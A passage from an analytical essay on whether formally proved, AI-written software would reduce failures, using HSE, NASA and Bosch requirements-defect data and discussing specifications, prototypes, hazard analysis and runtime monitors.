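The value of *c* is 14.7% in HSE's British incidents, if we count everything under "design and implementation" as a coding fault, and 53% among the NASA mission's problems in orbit.

| Record | *c* | Remaining if proofs remove half the coding faults | Remaining if proofs remove all of them | The same, with twice as much software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British incidents | 14.7% | 93% | 85% | 1.7 times the original number |
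| NASA problems in orbit | 53% | 74% | 47% | 0.94 times the original number |

The last column assumes that the additional software has all other kinds of failure at the old rate. On the British figures, even with perfect proofs, the total number of failures would return to its old level once the amount of software grew by 17%. On the NASA figures, that would take growth of 113%. The total would rise because there would be more programs, even though each would still be safer than before.

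Laurie Voss, quoted by Willison (2026), similarly argues that finding out what people want is a separate expense for every piece of software, so "that cost becomes the whole job" as the amount of software grows.

The rate of other failures may change too. If the amount of software grows by a factor *g*, and other failures per program change by a factor *r*, the new total as a multiple of the original is

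*g* × [*c*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *c*)*r*].

With perfect proofs and twice as much software, the total stays the same if *r* is 0.59 on the British figures or 1.06 on the NASA figures. Other failures would have to become 41% rarer per program on the British figures, but could become 6% more common on the NASA figures.

These sums are illustrations rather than forecasts. The British record has only 34 incidents, some of which didn't involve software, and the NASA figure comes from a single mission. Allowing for chance alone, the British total after doubling could be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.9 times the original. The NASA total could be from 0.7 to 1.2 times the original, so we can't tell from that data whether failures would rise or fall. AI may also make different mistakes from the people in these records. And much of the new software may be small personal programs that can't hurt anyone, in which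 case doubling the amount of software would not double the number of serious failures.

The remaining failures aren't all errors in stated intent. In the British figures, specification accounts for 44 of the remaining 85 percentage points, and installation, maintenance and later changes account for the rest. Some of those changes may have been to programs, in which case proofs could have prevented part of the harm.

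### Whether specifications are shorter than code

One reason to hope that *r* will fall is that a specification may be shorter than the program, and so easier to check. Gabriella Gonzalez (2026) disputes this in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, arguing that a document precise enough to generate a working program reliably must turn into code, or something very like it. Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for managing coding agents. Its specification is in English, but much of it consists of database fields, formulas and pseudocode.

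Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from the specification in another programming language. The result had several bugs, and even after Claude fixed them, the program made no progress on a simple test task. However, the specification was only one sixth as long as OpenAI's own program. We also cannot tell whether the new version failed because the specification had gaps or because the agent made coding mistakes, and coding agents have improved since March 2026.

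A formal specification can be shorter still, because it doesn't have to describe how the program works. Two conditions are enough to specify sorting, however complicated the sorting method is. But most of the code in a payroll program may be rules about tax, overtime and leave, and a complete specification has to include all of them. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI programming, goes further and claims, without offering measurements, that the formal specification for a messy real-world application is often much longer and harder to write than the program.

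Many programs could share specifications of basic components such as databases and operating systems, which would spread the work of writing them. The opinion article in Communications of the ACM estimates that 8 to 10 such specifications, designed to fit together, would take 100 to 120 person-years. Each employer would still have to specify its own overtime rules.

### The 588 requirements defects at Bosch

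People also hope that machines will find the mistakes in specifications. How many they could find depends on the kinds of mistakes. In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski classified 588 defects in the system requirements for a voltage converter that Bosch was developing for hybrid cars. The records cover four and a half years of work by about 50 people. Reviewers found 509 of the defects when they first checked the requirements, and the other 79 were found later.

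| Type of defect | Number | Share | Found after the review | Average repair time if found later (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 205 | 35% | 30 | 12 |
| Incomplete | 154 | 26% | 19 | 17 |
| Hard to modify | 75 | 13% | 3 | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 48 | 8% | 7 | 11 |
| Hard to trace to its source | 45 | 8% | 10 | 4 |
| Inconsistent | 31 | 5% | 9 | 29 |
| Impossible to verify | 29 | 5% | 0 | None found later |
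| No priority given | 1 | Under 1% | 1 | 3 |

If somebody has written the requirements formally, logic alone can find contradictions in them. This would be valuable, because reviewers missed 29% of the inconsistencies, about twice the rate for incorrect requirements, and inconsistencies took the longest to repair. One inconsistency, which involved 16 requirements for error signals in several documents, took 86 hours to repair. But only 5% of the defects were inconsistencies, while 61% were incorrect or incomplete requirements.

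A tool could also find some of the incomplete requirements. In 18 cases, somebody had created a parameter but never given it a value. Another ten involved gaps in diagrams of the converter's states, such as a missing condition that left the next state unclear. But 34 others arose because nobody had noted that a requirement applied only to some versions of the product. One of these requirements described a cooling fan, and finding the mistake requires knowing which versions have one.

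Incorrect requirements are even harder to detect. One should have limited a voltage to the sum of two values, but its author wrote only one of them. Seven of the incorrect requirements found late had a wrong sign or comparison, such as "less than" instead of "greater than". A formula with the wrong comparison is still well-formed, so a logic tool would detect the error only if the formula conflicted with another requirement.

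We can make a rough estimate from these cases. The 31 inconsistencies, 18 missing values and ten gaps in diagrams add up to 59, or 13% of the 438 defects classed as incorrect, incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent. The share would be 24% if a tool could also flag every ambiguous requirement for a person to resolve. The other 76% mostly require knowledge of the product or its purpose.

An AI that knows about cars might do better than a tool that uses only logic, for example by asking whether every converter has a fan. The Bosch study did not test such an AI.

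It also covers only one project, whose team took special care over the requirements. Two analysts separately classified 16 of the defects and agreed on 12, which is moderate agreement (kappa 0.57). The study doesn't include defects that nobody noticed, which are probably more often missing requirements than contradictions. Langenfeld and colleagues cite a study of two smaller specifications in which about 60% of the requirements defects were demands that nobody had stated, compared with 26% incomplete requirements at Bosch. Since the Bosch study counts only requirements defects, it gives no value for *c*.

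### Lost programmers, early prototypes and undue trust

A programmer who turns a specification into code has to think about each case and may ask about one the specification leaves out. Critics of the proposals can fairly worry about losing this check, especially since the agents in *AM-Bench* seldom asked about gaps. The Bosch records suggest the loss might be smaller than it sounds, at least while programmers are writing code. Langenfeld and colleagues could establish when people found 76 of the 79 later defects.

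- Later work on the requirements: 18%
- Design reviews: 20%
- Tests of individual modules: 3%
- Tests of the whole system: 30%
- Tests in a vehicle: 24%
- Other: 5%

There is no separate category for coding, so people can have found at most about four of these defects while writing code. However, the engineers who originally reviewed the requirements worked in the relevant fields, and they found most of the 588 defects. If AI replaced those engineers, the project would lose its best reviewers. Having fewer people write code would matter mainly if it left fewer people who understood the product.

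More than half of the later defects appeared only in tests of the whole system or in a vehicle, which supports the argument for quick prototypes. If AI can produce a working version in a day, people can try it before they commit to the requirements. The zoo would soon find out about the teacher with a class of children. Earlier discovery would also save work, since the average repair took 3 hours during later work on the requirements and 23 hours during vehicle tests. That increase is about sevenfold, far less than the hundredfold increase people often quote.

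A prototype can reveal only the errors that its test environment triggers, though. Mars Polar Lander's software would have worked well in a simulation with perfect leg sensors. Prototypes can also introduce errors. In seven of the Bosch cases, engineers entered a plausible guess for a parameter so they could run a test before the hardware data arrived, then forgot to replace it. A team that builds many quick versions will make many such guesses.

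Finally, a proof may make people too confident. Kleppmann wants people to stop reading code, and they might stop testing it too. The post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* criticises enthusiasts for assuming that formal work can't be sloppy. We don't know how much testing people would give up, but the effect could be large. If testing now stops half of the errors that proofs don't prevent, and teams with proved code stop testing, twice as many of those errors would reach release. Even with perfect proofs and no additional software, failures would then be 1.7 times the original number on the British figures and 0.94 times on the NASA figures.

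### Hazard analysis and checks while the system runs

Engineers can look for wrong requirements without starting from the specification. In a hazard analysis, they start from something that must not happen and work backwards through its possible causes. In Jackson's aircraft example, the hazard is landing without reverse thrust. The software might keep reverse thrust off because no pulses arrive from the wheels. The pulses might be missing because a sensor has failed or because the wheels aren't turning, and the wheels might not turn because the runway is wet. Each cause leads to a new requirement, a back-up device or a reason to accept the risk.

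A fault tree adds probabilities to this analysis. If each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 landings, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same landing once in a million landings. The assumption of independence is the weak point of this calculation. For example, the two channels of the Boeing 717's engine controller used the same type of resistor, and the joints cracked in both.

The evidence for hazard analysis is mostly indirect. It led the experts who reviewed Mars Polar Lander to ask the right question, but it did not lead to a test. Lutz and Mikulski thought more hazard analysis would be worthwhile on critical spacecraft. Neither fact shows how many accidents the method prevents. There is slightly more direct evidence for a practice at Bosch, where a test engineer attended every requirements review. Reviewers found 29 requirements that were impossible to verify, and nobody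 found another one later.

Engineers can also have the system check its assumptions while it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for a self-driving car, but report no test of the design. A monitor compares what the car observes with the world model. If the two disagree, a simpler back-up system takes over and brings the car to a safe state, since just switching off the controller would be dangerous. The back-up should rely on weaker assumptions than the main system. Ammann's plan includes similar monitors.

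Past accidents give some idea of how well it might work. On Mars Polar Lander, the software had already recorded a touchdown when the radar detected the ground 40 metres below. Both couldn't be right, so a check at that moment could have cleared the false record, even if the engineers didn't know that deploying the legs had caused it.

Ariane 5's software detected the overflow but had only an identical back-up to hand over to, which shows that detecting a false assumption isn't enough. A back-up helps only if it can work when the main system's assumptions are false.

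Proofs could make such checks easier to design, because a formal proof that *W* and *S* imply *R* has to state every assumption it uses. Engineers could then decide which assumptions the system can monitor, which they can test beforehand and which they have to accept. Boeing's assumption about pilots would be difficult to monitor, because by the time the software detected that a crew was not responding, it might be too late to recover. Monitoring assumptions would not have helped the teacher at the zoo, because the assumptions about the turnstile were true but the requirement was wrong.
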